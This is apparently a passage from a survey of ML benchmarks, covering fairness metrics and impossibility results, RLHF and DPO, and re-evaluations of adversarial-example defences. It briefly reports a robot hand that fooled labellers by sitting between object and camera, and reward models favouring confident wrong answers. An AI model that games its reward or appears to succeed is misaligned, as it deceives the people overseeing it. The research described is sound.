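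That convenience made the method easy to apply to different subjects, but it also limits what the method can detect. Two situations can produce identical statistics for different reasons, one of which most people would consider fair and the other not. Hardt and colleagues proved that no test using only those three columns can distinguish such cases.

### The standard experiment

With these formulas, a worry about courts and banks became an experiment that runs on a laptop. The researcher downloads a table in which each row is a person, chooses one column to predict and another as the protected attribute, usually sex or race, and trains an ordinary classifier as a baseline. Many new methods then train a second classifier to minimize

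prediction error + λ × fairness gap,

where λ sets how much accuracy the model may give up to close the gap. Each value of λ produces one point on a plot of accuracy against the gap, and the points form a curve. A method looks better than its rivals if its curve shows higher accuracy at the same gap.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the datasets used in fairness research. It covered seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops from 2014 to June 2021 and found 558 papers on fairness, which used 226 datasets in total. Adult appeared in 118 papers, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. More than 100 datasets appeared in only one paper.

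The Adult dataset comes from a US census survey of March 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its creators made it to compare algorithms on socially relevant data. Fabris and colleagues call the task contrived. The $50,000 threshold is also arbitrary, and moving it can change how accurate and fair a model appears.

The German Credit dataset describes people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. Many papers use it to study discrimination by sex, which the data don't reliably record. One code covers both women who are married, separated or divorced and men who are single. A statistician published a correction in 2019, and Fabris and colleagues found papers still extracting "sex" from that column two years later.

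The COMPAS dataset at least concerns a real decision, but its outcome column records new arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a model could satisfy equalized odds on the data and still have unequal error rates across racial groups when predicting actual offending.

Fabris and colleagues suggest that these datasets became standard because influential early papers, and ProPublica's article, had used them. Researchers with a new method then had a reason to test it on the same datasets, because reviewers could see that they had not invented data to suit it. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) lists the popularity of Adult and COMPAS among its reasons for choosing them. When *FFB* (2023) introduced a common benchmark, it added newer census datasets but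 kept all three of the older ones.

Like the robustness package, the fairness package was easy to adopt, but it was less suited to a leaderboard. RobustBench can rank models by a single number, but the fairness curves of two methods may cross, and a method that does best on demographic parity may do poorly on equalized odds. Researchers also prepared the COMPAS data in different ways, which made their results hard to compare.

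### Why no score can satisfy everyone

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan soon showed, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), that ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness criteria were incompatible. They considered three properties of a risk score: it is calibrated within each group, the average score of people who reoffend is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who don't. The last two properties extend equalized odds from yes-or-no ratings to scores.

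Their theorem allows only two exceptions. Either the score predicts perfectly, or both groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people who reoffend. The reason takes only a few lines. If a score is calibrated, its average in a group must equal the group's base rate p. Let u be the average score of reoffenders and v the average score of everyone else. Then

p = p × u + (1 − p) × v.

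The fairness conditions require u and v to be the same in both groups. But for given values of u and v, the equation holds for only one base rate p, so groups with different base rates cannot both satisfy it. The exception is a score that is never wrong, where u = 1 and v = 0 and the equation holds for every p.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The result applies to any way of assigning probabilities, so a panel of human experts would face the same conflict.

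Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar conclusion for yes-or-no ratings. She used an identity linking the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), the base rate p and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose there are two groups of 3,000 defendants, and 50% of one group and 40% of the other reoffend. In both groups, the score misses 35% of reoffenders, and 60% of its high-risk ratings are correct.

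| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (65%) | 975 | 780 |
| Everyone rated high risk (previous row ÷ 0.6) | 1,625 | 1,300 |
| People wrongly rated high risk | 650 | 520 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The 14-point gap arises even though nobody in this example has treated the groups differently. It follows from the base rates and the two quantities assumed to be equal. If the first group's false positive rate is lowered to 29% while 60% of its high-risk ratings are still correct, the score must miss 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. If the score still misses 35%, then 69% of the group's high-risk ratings will be correct, so the same rating will imply a different chance of reoffending in each group.

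The base rates in the Broward County data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, close to those in the example. The imbalance that ProPublica found was therefore unavoidable for any imperfect score that met Northpointe's standard on those data, though it could still be harmful. This conclusion also depends on the recorded rates, which count arrests rather than crimes.

Chouldechova also modelled how the imbalance would affect punishment. In her simplest model, a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in punishment between the groups is then that penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In the example above, if a high-risk rating added a year to a defendant's sentence, those in the first group who don't reoffend would serve about seven and a half weeks more on average than their counterparts in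 the second.

She had no formula for choosing between the standards, and described fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". In the 2016 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, she also noted that equal error rates overall can hide unequal ones among defendants with similar criminal records. Somebody therefore also has to decide how finely to divide the groups.

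The choice of metric depends partly on whether a person makes the decisions or is judged by them. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that predictive parity matters more to decision-makers, who want to know what a rating means. The people they judge may care more about error rates. Someone who will not reoffend, for example, will want to know how often the score wrongly labels people like them.

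### A field that divided over its own theorem

The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues appeared in September 2016, four months after ProPublica's article. Fairness researchers therefore knew almost from the start that no single score could represent everything people meant by fairness, whereas robustness researchers had an agreed target.

Researchers kept using metrics. The theorem rules out meeting several standards at once, but a researcher can still pick one and publish better results on it. Adult and COMPAS remained the most popular datasets through 2021, and later studies re-tested and compared the resulting methods.

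Other researchers concluded that the interesting problem was now how to choose a standard, and that mathematics could not solve it. They turned to law and social science, audited products already in use, and wrote documentation such as model cards. The field's own conference published both kinds of work, including a 2019 critique of the metrics by a legal scholar, a sociologist, two computer scientists and the technology researcher danah boyd.

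### The judge outside the frame

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* by Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argues that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, and that a model is only one part of an institution. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs. Fairness research usually drew that box around the model, so its calculations left out everything else, including the person who acts on the prediction.

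Pretrial risk scores, for example, inform a judge's decision to release defendants, set bail or detain them, but judges follow the scores inconsistently. Suppose a score wrongly rates 30% of harmless defendants in each of two groups as high risk. The false positive rates are equal, so a fairness metric that compares them shows no gap. But if a judge detains 90% of those defendants from one group and 60% from the other, and releases everyone rated low risk, then 27% of harmless defendants in the first group go to jail, compared with 18% in the second.

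Selbst and colleagues also object to reusing the same "fair" code in different settings. An employer screening CVs may do little harm by interviewing a few unsuitable people, whereas a false positive in a criminal court can keep someone in jail. Introducing a score can also change the institution. Punishment has several purposes, including rehabilitation, deterrence and incapacitation, and a judge who sees a dangerousness score may start to give incapacitation more weight. Sometimes it is best not to build the tool, but a researcher who starts with a model to improve won't consider that option.

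Their deeper complaint is that a formula leaves out how people argue over the meaning of fairness through courts, legislation and protest, which they consider part of the concept. Much of discrimination law also depends on why and how someone made a decision, which a table of outcomes doesn't record. Researchers who agree that fairness is a formula can declare the problem solved because they have redefined it as one that a computer can solve. This is close to absorption as defined earlier, though Selbst and colleagues, who had worked in the field themselves, criticize its general method and call most of the individual papers excellent on their own terms.

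The standard datasets support the criticism that fairness research leaves out the institution making the decision. Adult contains no decisions. German Credit includes only people who got a loan, so it omits the applicants the bank turned away. According to Fabris and colleagues, the COMPAS data don't clearly indicate whether a defendant was detained or released before trial. A researcher therefore could not use these datasets to include a judge's or loan officer's decisions in an experiment.

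*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) accepts much of this criticism but defends the formal work. It argues that computing research can measure a social problem, force people to state exactly what they want, show what technology cannot do, and draw public attention to an old injustice through a new example. The COMPAS dispute did all of this. One side called the score biased and the other denied it, but once the definitions were written down, anybody could download the data and confirm that both calculations were right. The impossibility results also gave courts a reason to distrust any vendor who promises a score that is fair in every sense.

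Selbst and colleagues rely on those results when they argue that the social setting has to determine which definition applies. Their argument would be weaker without the formulas they criticize. Their objection is much stronger against papers that rank algorithms on the Adult dataset than against ProPublica, whose reporters measured a score that a county was using on actual defendants. But ProPublica calculated its error rates by comparing scores with later arrests. To find out how many people stayed in jail because of COMPAS, the reporters would have needed to compare judges' decisions with what the judges would have decided without it.

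## How following human intentions became a preference-prediction problem

### Goals that people can judge but not write down

The people who turned preference alignment into a formula already worked on AI safety. They started from a problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, but somebody has to write the rule that determines the reward. In a video game the rule can be the score, but nobody knows how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings. A rule that is nearly right may reward behaviour that nobody wants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) connected this problem to concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", citing *Concrete Problems* and *Superintelligence*, a 2014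 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

People who cannot write a rule for a task can often still recognize the better of two attempts. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind therefore showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips. According to OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

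"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on tasks with a known score, hidden from the program. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, and in one the program never got past the first level.

Both laboratories presented the project as safety research. OpenAI's post opens by calling it a step towards safe AI systems, and *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) introduces it as part of DeepMind's work on technical AI safety. OpenAI also described a failure in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

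In the paper, Christiano and colleagues call the learned reward function a "preference-predictor". Safety researchers themselves had restated their worry as a prediction problem.

### From video clips to ChatGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, because people express complicated values in language. The researchers, all at OpenAI, gave both safety and usefulness as reasons, calling this "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks." Their labellers picked the best of four continuations of a passage. With 5,000 such choices, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write in a more cheerful or more descriptive style. Labellers preferred the descriptive version to the original model's text 86% of the time.

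Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 choices by labellers to train models to summarize articles. The resulting models were what they called "smart copiers", mostly copying whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. This may be partly because some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues warned that testing a model with the same pool of labellers used to train it shows only that the model has fitted their judgments, which may not reflect what matters.

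*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor. The paper's priority was to make GPT-3 more useful, because OpenAI was selling access to the model and it often failed to do what customers asked. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of its answers to each of many other prompts. A version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) was trained on these rankings, and labellers preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

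Christiano and Leike co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which makes the long-term argument in its closing discussion. Ouyang and colleagues call RLHF a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems, but acknowledge that work on current models doesn't directly address problems that only superhuman ones would have. They also argue that developers won't use a safety method unless it is cheap. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

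OpenAI (2022) said in ChatGPT's launch post that it had used the same methods with slightly different data, including conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. The trainers ranked alternative replies "by quality". OpenAI described the release as a way to get users' feedback and a step in deploying "increasingly safe and useful AI systems".

### How choices become a reward

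The mathematics is older than any of this. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives every option a hidden score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one over the other. Chess ratings work in a similar way. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A reward model is a neural network, usually itself a language model with a modified output, that reads a prompt and an answer and produces r. To train it, developers minimize

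−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

over all the recorded comparisons, which makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without such an allowance, the model treats a careless click as almost impossible whenever the gap is large.

The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the gap between their rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would change none of the predictions. If both answers are dangerous, the reward model therefore learns from the comparison which one the labeller disliked less, but not that both are unacceptable.

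The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Its goal is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the language model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. For a single answer y to a prompt x, the penalty is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). With β = 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times as likely has its reward reduced by 0.23 points.

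The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from answers like those of the starting model, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable. Christiano and colleagues saw the same problem in the game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, their program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. With language models, researchers call the general problem reward over-optimization.

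### Removing the reward model

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used four networks: the language model being trained, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, and a network that estimated how much reward to expect. The language model also had to keep generating new answers throughout this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that most of this was avoidable.

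They began with the goal above, average reward minus the drift penalty, which has an exact solution. For a reward function r, the best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In other words, take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is of little direct use, because computing Z(x) means adding up a term for every possible answer to the prompt. But it can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the model:

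r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and cancels. Write y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, and define the margin as

m = β × [ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ].

The probability of the recorded choice is then σ(m), and the loss is −log σ(m). Training the language model to reduce this loss fits a reward model and finds the best language model for it at the same time.

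Suppose β is 0.1. Training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer by 2 nats relative to the starting model and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the preferred answer is now about 7 times as likely as before and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely.) Then

- margin = 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5
- implied probability of the recorded choice = σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62
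- loss = −ln σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47

Before training, the two models were identical, so the margin was 0, the probability 0.5 and the loss 0.69. Each pair changes the model in proportion to the probability the model still gives to the wrong choice. For this pair, that probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38, so its next effect on the model will be smaller. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

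The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would also be 0.47 if the preferred answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 nat and the rejected answer's by 6. A model can therefore improve on this measure while becoming less likely to give the answer that people preferred.

### A method that fitted a university

The DPO paper had six authors, all at Stanford. They reused comparisons that OpenAI researchers had collected for an earlier project on summaries, along with 170,000 dialogues released by Anthropic, so they did not have to hire contractors to produce training data. Their largest models had 6 billion parameters and were free to download. DPO needs no new text from the model during training, and they reported good results with almost no tuning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the procedure to supervised learning, the training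 on labelled examples that machine-learning students already know.

PPO was much harder to use from outside a large company. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available model trained with PPO on the Anthropic dialogues, they found no prompt or setting that made it better than the base model. This is weak evidence against PPO itself, since the fault may have been in that model, but it indicates the difficulty a doctoral student would have faced.

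The public comparisons, the open models and a one-line loss together made a standardized package like the one Fujimura described in cancer research. The DPO paper mentions safety in passing, as one of several reasons to control what a model says, and presents its contribution as a simpler, more stable algorithm.

### One loss for harm, accuracy and style

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, training a separate model for each with the same loss. The models learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, summarize Reddit posts, and answer questions of all kinds helpfully. For the film reviews, a program that detects positive sentiment labelled the pairs, so the preferences did not come from people.

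The loss does not distinguish between preferences about harm, accuracy and style. One rejected answer might recommend a fatal dose of a medicine, and another might merely be clumsily phrased. If training has shifted the probabilities by the same amounts in both cases, both pairs have a loss of 0.47. Whether preference training makes a model safer therefore depends on which prompts the developers choose, what they tell the labellers to look for, and what the labellers can notice. OpenAI made a similar point about facts in ChatGPT's launch post, where it listed the lack of a "source of truth" during reinforcement learning as one reason false answers were hard to fix.

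When a customer asked InstructGPT for something harmful, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Ouyang and colleagues gave priority to helpfulness during training, but told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". At first they also asked labellers whether each answer was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text.

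They replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer gave harmful advice or insulted a protected group. Most of these problems turned up too rarely in ordinary customer requests to show a statistically significant difference between models. The reward model learned only from the overall rankings, which already combined all such considerations.

InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in some respects but not others. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain nothing that isn't in the source, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Its scores on two tests of social bias did not improve. InstructGPT had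 been trained mostly to follow instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues suggested that its greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually did so even when that could cause harm.

### Win rates and a crowd of variants

The usual score in this field is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a method's answer to a baseline answer. Ouyang and colleagues paid people to judge, while Rafailov and colleagues mostly used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which made evaluation fast and cheap. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%.

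Rafailov and colleagues also checked GPT-4's judgements against those of human volunteers. When comparing the two methods' summaries, GPT-4 agreed with a person 67% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 65% of the time. But GPT-4's verdicts depended on the wording of the question. It preferred DPO's summaries in 47% of cases when asked only which summary was better, and in 54% when also asked which was more concise. People preferred them in 58%. The simpler question led GPT-4 to favour longer and more repetitive summaries, and would have reversed the ranking of the two methods. The researchers used the question about concision for their main results because it produced verdicts closer to the human ones.

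Reward models are themselves scored on how often they pick the answer that a person picked. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward models matched a labeller's choice nearly as often as another labeller did.

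Public leaderboards soon standardized both win rates and reward-model accuracy. AlpacaEval uses a strong language model to compare each entrant's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, and RewardBench ranks reward models by their accuracy on prepared pairs of answers. Neither score directly measures harm. Even a model with a 100% win rate could need improvement, because an answer can beat the baseline and still be wrong.

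Because the loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) fit on one line and judging the results was inexpensive, changing the loss was the obvious idea for the next paper. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, describes two early examples. Identity preference optimization (IPO) works from pairwise preferences without assuming a reward model behind them. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label saying whether each answer is desirable, which is easier to collect from a product's users than pairs are. SimPO removes the frozen reference model, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) handles pairs of answers that people find equally good. Some of these changes make training cheaper or data easier to get, but all of the methods, like DPO, still take their definition of a better answer from the data.

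*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviewed work on the method, and research continued into 2026 with papers such as *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), on training with answers that the current model has just written. Preference training remained a common way to shape a chatbot's answers, but developers increasingly used rewards that a computer can check for mathematics and programming.

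### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues divided the method's problems into those that better practice could fix and those that would remain however well developers applied it. They put careless, biased or unrepresentative labellers in the first group. Ouyang and colleagues had already conceded that their model reflected the preferences of some 40 contractors, the researchers who instructed them, and the customers whose prompts they used.

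The problems that would remain are harder to dismiss. One is that people cannot reliably judge difficult work. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Another is that a reward model learns what labellers approve of, which differs from what is good. Training then favours whatever exploits the difference, such as sounding confident when wrong. The robot hand in front of the camera had fooled labellers in this way in 2017. Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF is not a complete framework for safe AI and that developers need several independent safeguards.

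*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong thing to aim for, even if someone could measure them properly. It objects to what it calls the preferentist assumption that human values amount to preferences and that an aligned system is one that satisfies them.

A single reward number implies that every consideration can be traded against every other. Yet someone may have no settled view on whether a blunt, honest answer is better or worse than a kind, evasive one, and a forced choice will still produce a label. The comparison also doesn't record the reasons for a preference. If one labeller rejects an answer because it is cruel and another rejects it because it is too long, the reward model receives the same information from both. People's preferences also change, conflict from one situation to another, and are sometimes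 antisocial, so satisfying them is not always right. Adding up many labellers' choices hides their disagreements.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with the norms of its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those norms. They describe their arguments as brief and don't claim that any is decisive.

The usual reply is that other alignment methods will need to build on learned preferences. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about the Casper paper, quotes Christiano's 2023 description of RLHF as a "basic solution" that makes it easier to work on harder alignment problems. One approach to those problems is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge a question too difficult to assess alone. Debate still needs a way to train a model on human verdicts, which RLHF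 provides.

This answers Casper and colleagues fairly well, and they don't really dispute it, since they want to supplement RLHF as well as understand it better. It answers Zhi-Xuan and colleagues less well, because further layers don't help if the first has the wrong target. A defender could respond that labellers can just as well judge which of two answers better fits the role of a good assistant, and that developers could train on those judgments with the same loss. That seems right, but a defender who says this concedes that the important decisions are what to tell the labellers and who gets to write those instructions, and the mathematics doesn't determine either.

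Defenders of the robustness benchmark could show that their test was a necessary step, at least against some attackers. There is no comparable proof that preference training is a necessary step toward safe AI. The argument for it is an engineering judgment that later methods will need the same components. That judgment is a better reason to build those later methods than to develop another variant of DPO with a slightly higher win rate.

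## Re-evaluation experiments and whether higher scores meant progress

The people who invent a method usually run the first tests. In a re-evaluation, other researchers repeat those tests under more demanding or more uniform conditions. This has happened in all three waves, and it is the most direct way to find out whether a higher score came from a better method.

### Defences that failed against better attacks

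The best-known re-evaluation of defences against adversarial examples is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). It covered the nine papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning venue, that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical proof. The attacks kept to the limits on pixel changes that each paper had set, and they broke six of the nine defences completely and one partly.

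All seven broken defences depended on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Such defences stop projected gradient descent (PGD) and similar attacks from finding adversarial images, but the images still exist and the model is no more robust. Some of the seven passed the image through a step that has no useful gradient. Others changed the image or the network at random, or ran such a long calculation on the image that the gradient vanished or exploded.

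Athalye and colleagues had a technique for each case. If a defence cleaned up the image with a step that has no gradient, they ran the step as normal but calculated the gradient as if it did nothing, which works because cleaning barely changes the image. They called the general version Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences that relied on long calculations, they searched only among images that the calculation would leave unchanged.

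Four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, though Athalye and colleagues argued that its underlying principle had failed and that only imperfections in the implementation had stopped their best attack. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, in line with its creators' results.

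Researchers partly learned from this and began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the newer defences were therefore sound. It took thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and circumvented all of them. Most were no more robust than the baseline model they were supposed to improve on.

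Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Several papers also claimed that their defence worked even better when combined with adversarial training, but many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial images, the model doesn't learn to resist an attack that does find them.

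Tramèr and colleagues' results are hard to attribute to cherry-picking, although the thirteen defences they attacked were not a random sample. They selected one defence for each idea they wanted to study and published the results for their whole initial selection. They also contacted the defences' creators before publication. One team didn't reply, and all the others accepted that the attacks worked.

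The same mistakes were still getting through peer review in 2024. Sabre, a defence that cleans up an image before a network classifies it, appeared that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. Its creators claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) pointed out that some of the reported figures were impossible. Sabre's reported accuracy was about 93% against an attacker who could change every pixel by half its range, enough to turn any picture into a plain grey square. On a set of speech recordings, its reported accuracy rose from 84% without an attack to 96% under one.

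The cause was a misuse of BPDA. Sabre already had a usable gradient, and its creators' test code replaced it with a worse one. Carlini changed one line to remove the replacement, and with enough attack steps accuracy fell to 0%. Sabre's creators then released three revised versions, and he broke each with a similarly small change. In one of them, a faulty rounding function made the gradient point away from the adversarial images. In the last, the standard attack *raised* accuracy to 100%, so he reversed the sign of its step size, and accuracy fell to 4%.

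This is Carlini's account. Sabre's creators said during the exchange that some of the changes restored parts of the original design. But the impossible figures appeared in the published paper, where reviewers could have seen them.

Later the same year, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a more careful proposal in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defence looks at several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. Its creators had tested it with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. They also made the seemingly persuasive argument that unrestricted attacks on the model produced changes that looked to people like the target class, as they do with models that really are robust.

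Zhang and colleagues reproduced the AutoAttack result and then tried harder, using 100 test images.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, aimed at a version with simple averaging in place of the special combining rule | 32.6% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% |
| Also using more steps and a different error measure | 11.3% |

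Combining this attack with another reduced accuracy to 10.9%. AutoAttack had therefore overestimated the model's robustness by about 51 percentage points. The defence uses randomness, so this case supports Croce and colleagues' decision to exclude such defences from their leaderboard, RobustBench.

The first version of the re-evaluation also had a bug. Its attack ran in stages and reset the pixel limit at each one, so some changes were up to ten times larger than allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the error. The corrected attack still broke the defence. The re-evaluation team now saves the altered images and checks them with a separate program.

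### The slow rise of the CIFAR-10 record

Adversarial training has held up under re-evaluation. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy against their own attack in 2017, and their method scores 44.04% on the RobustBench leaderboard today. RobustBench tests old and new models the same way, so it gives a fairly reliable history of the field. The table gives the best CIFAR-10 result among papers published up to each date.

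| Papers published up to | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |
| April 2026 | 73.7% |

The gains are real, but three-quarters of them came by 2020, and it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from better ideas. The leading entry was trained on 300 million synthetic images, while the original CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 photographs. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a study of forms of adversarial training that need less computation, argues that the entries differ so much in network design, computation and synthetic data that nobody can tell what the training method contributed.

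In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested how far this approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted formulas to predict how robustness would improve with each. The formulas suggested that earlier leading teams had trained overly large networks on too few images. One of their models beat the previous approach by about a percentage point with the same computing budget and less than a third of the parameters. A larger run reached 73.71%, which is the current record and about three points above the earlier one.

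The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. This estimate extrapolates far beyond any run the team could do, and a better training method would change it.

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated why there should be a ceiling by examining the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy. Assuming they would also have correctly classified every image the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

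They judged 727 of the altered images invalid because too few of the four human judges could find the labelled object in them. In 39% of these, the model and most of the judges had made the same wrong choice. For example, an attack might have made a blurry horse look like a different animal. The benchmark's pixel limit is supposed to be too small to alter the true label, but attacks on a highly robust model apparently do alter it for about 7% of the test set.

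Without the invalid images, the model scores 79.49% and the average person 96.46%. A fault in the test therefore explains part of the apparent gap between models and people, but most of the gap remains. The human benchmark is based on only three judges, all from the team that holds the record. The team acknowledges that this is a weak basis, and it put some of the images online so that others could try them.

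No model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has overtaken theirs as of April 2026. MeanSparse added a filter to their network and reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a version of the attack that used BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench is still one from 2023, at 42.66%.

These figures seem to reflect both how hard the problem is and how few people are still trying to beat the record. The CIFAR-10 list contains no paper dated after 2024, and Rando and colleagues describe a shift of the whole field towards language models.

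### Whether robust accuracy carries over to anything else

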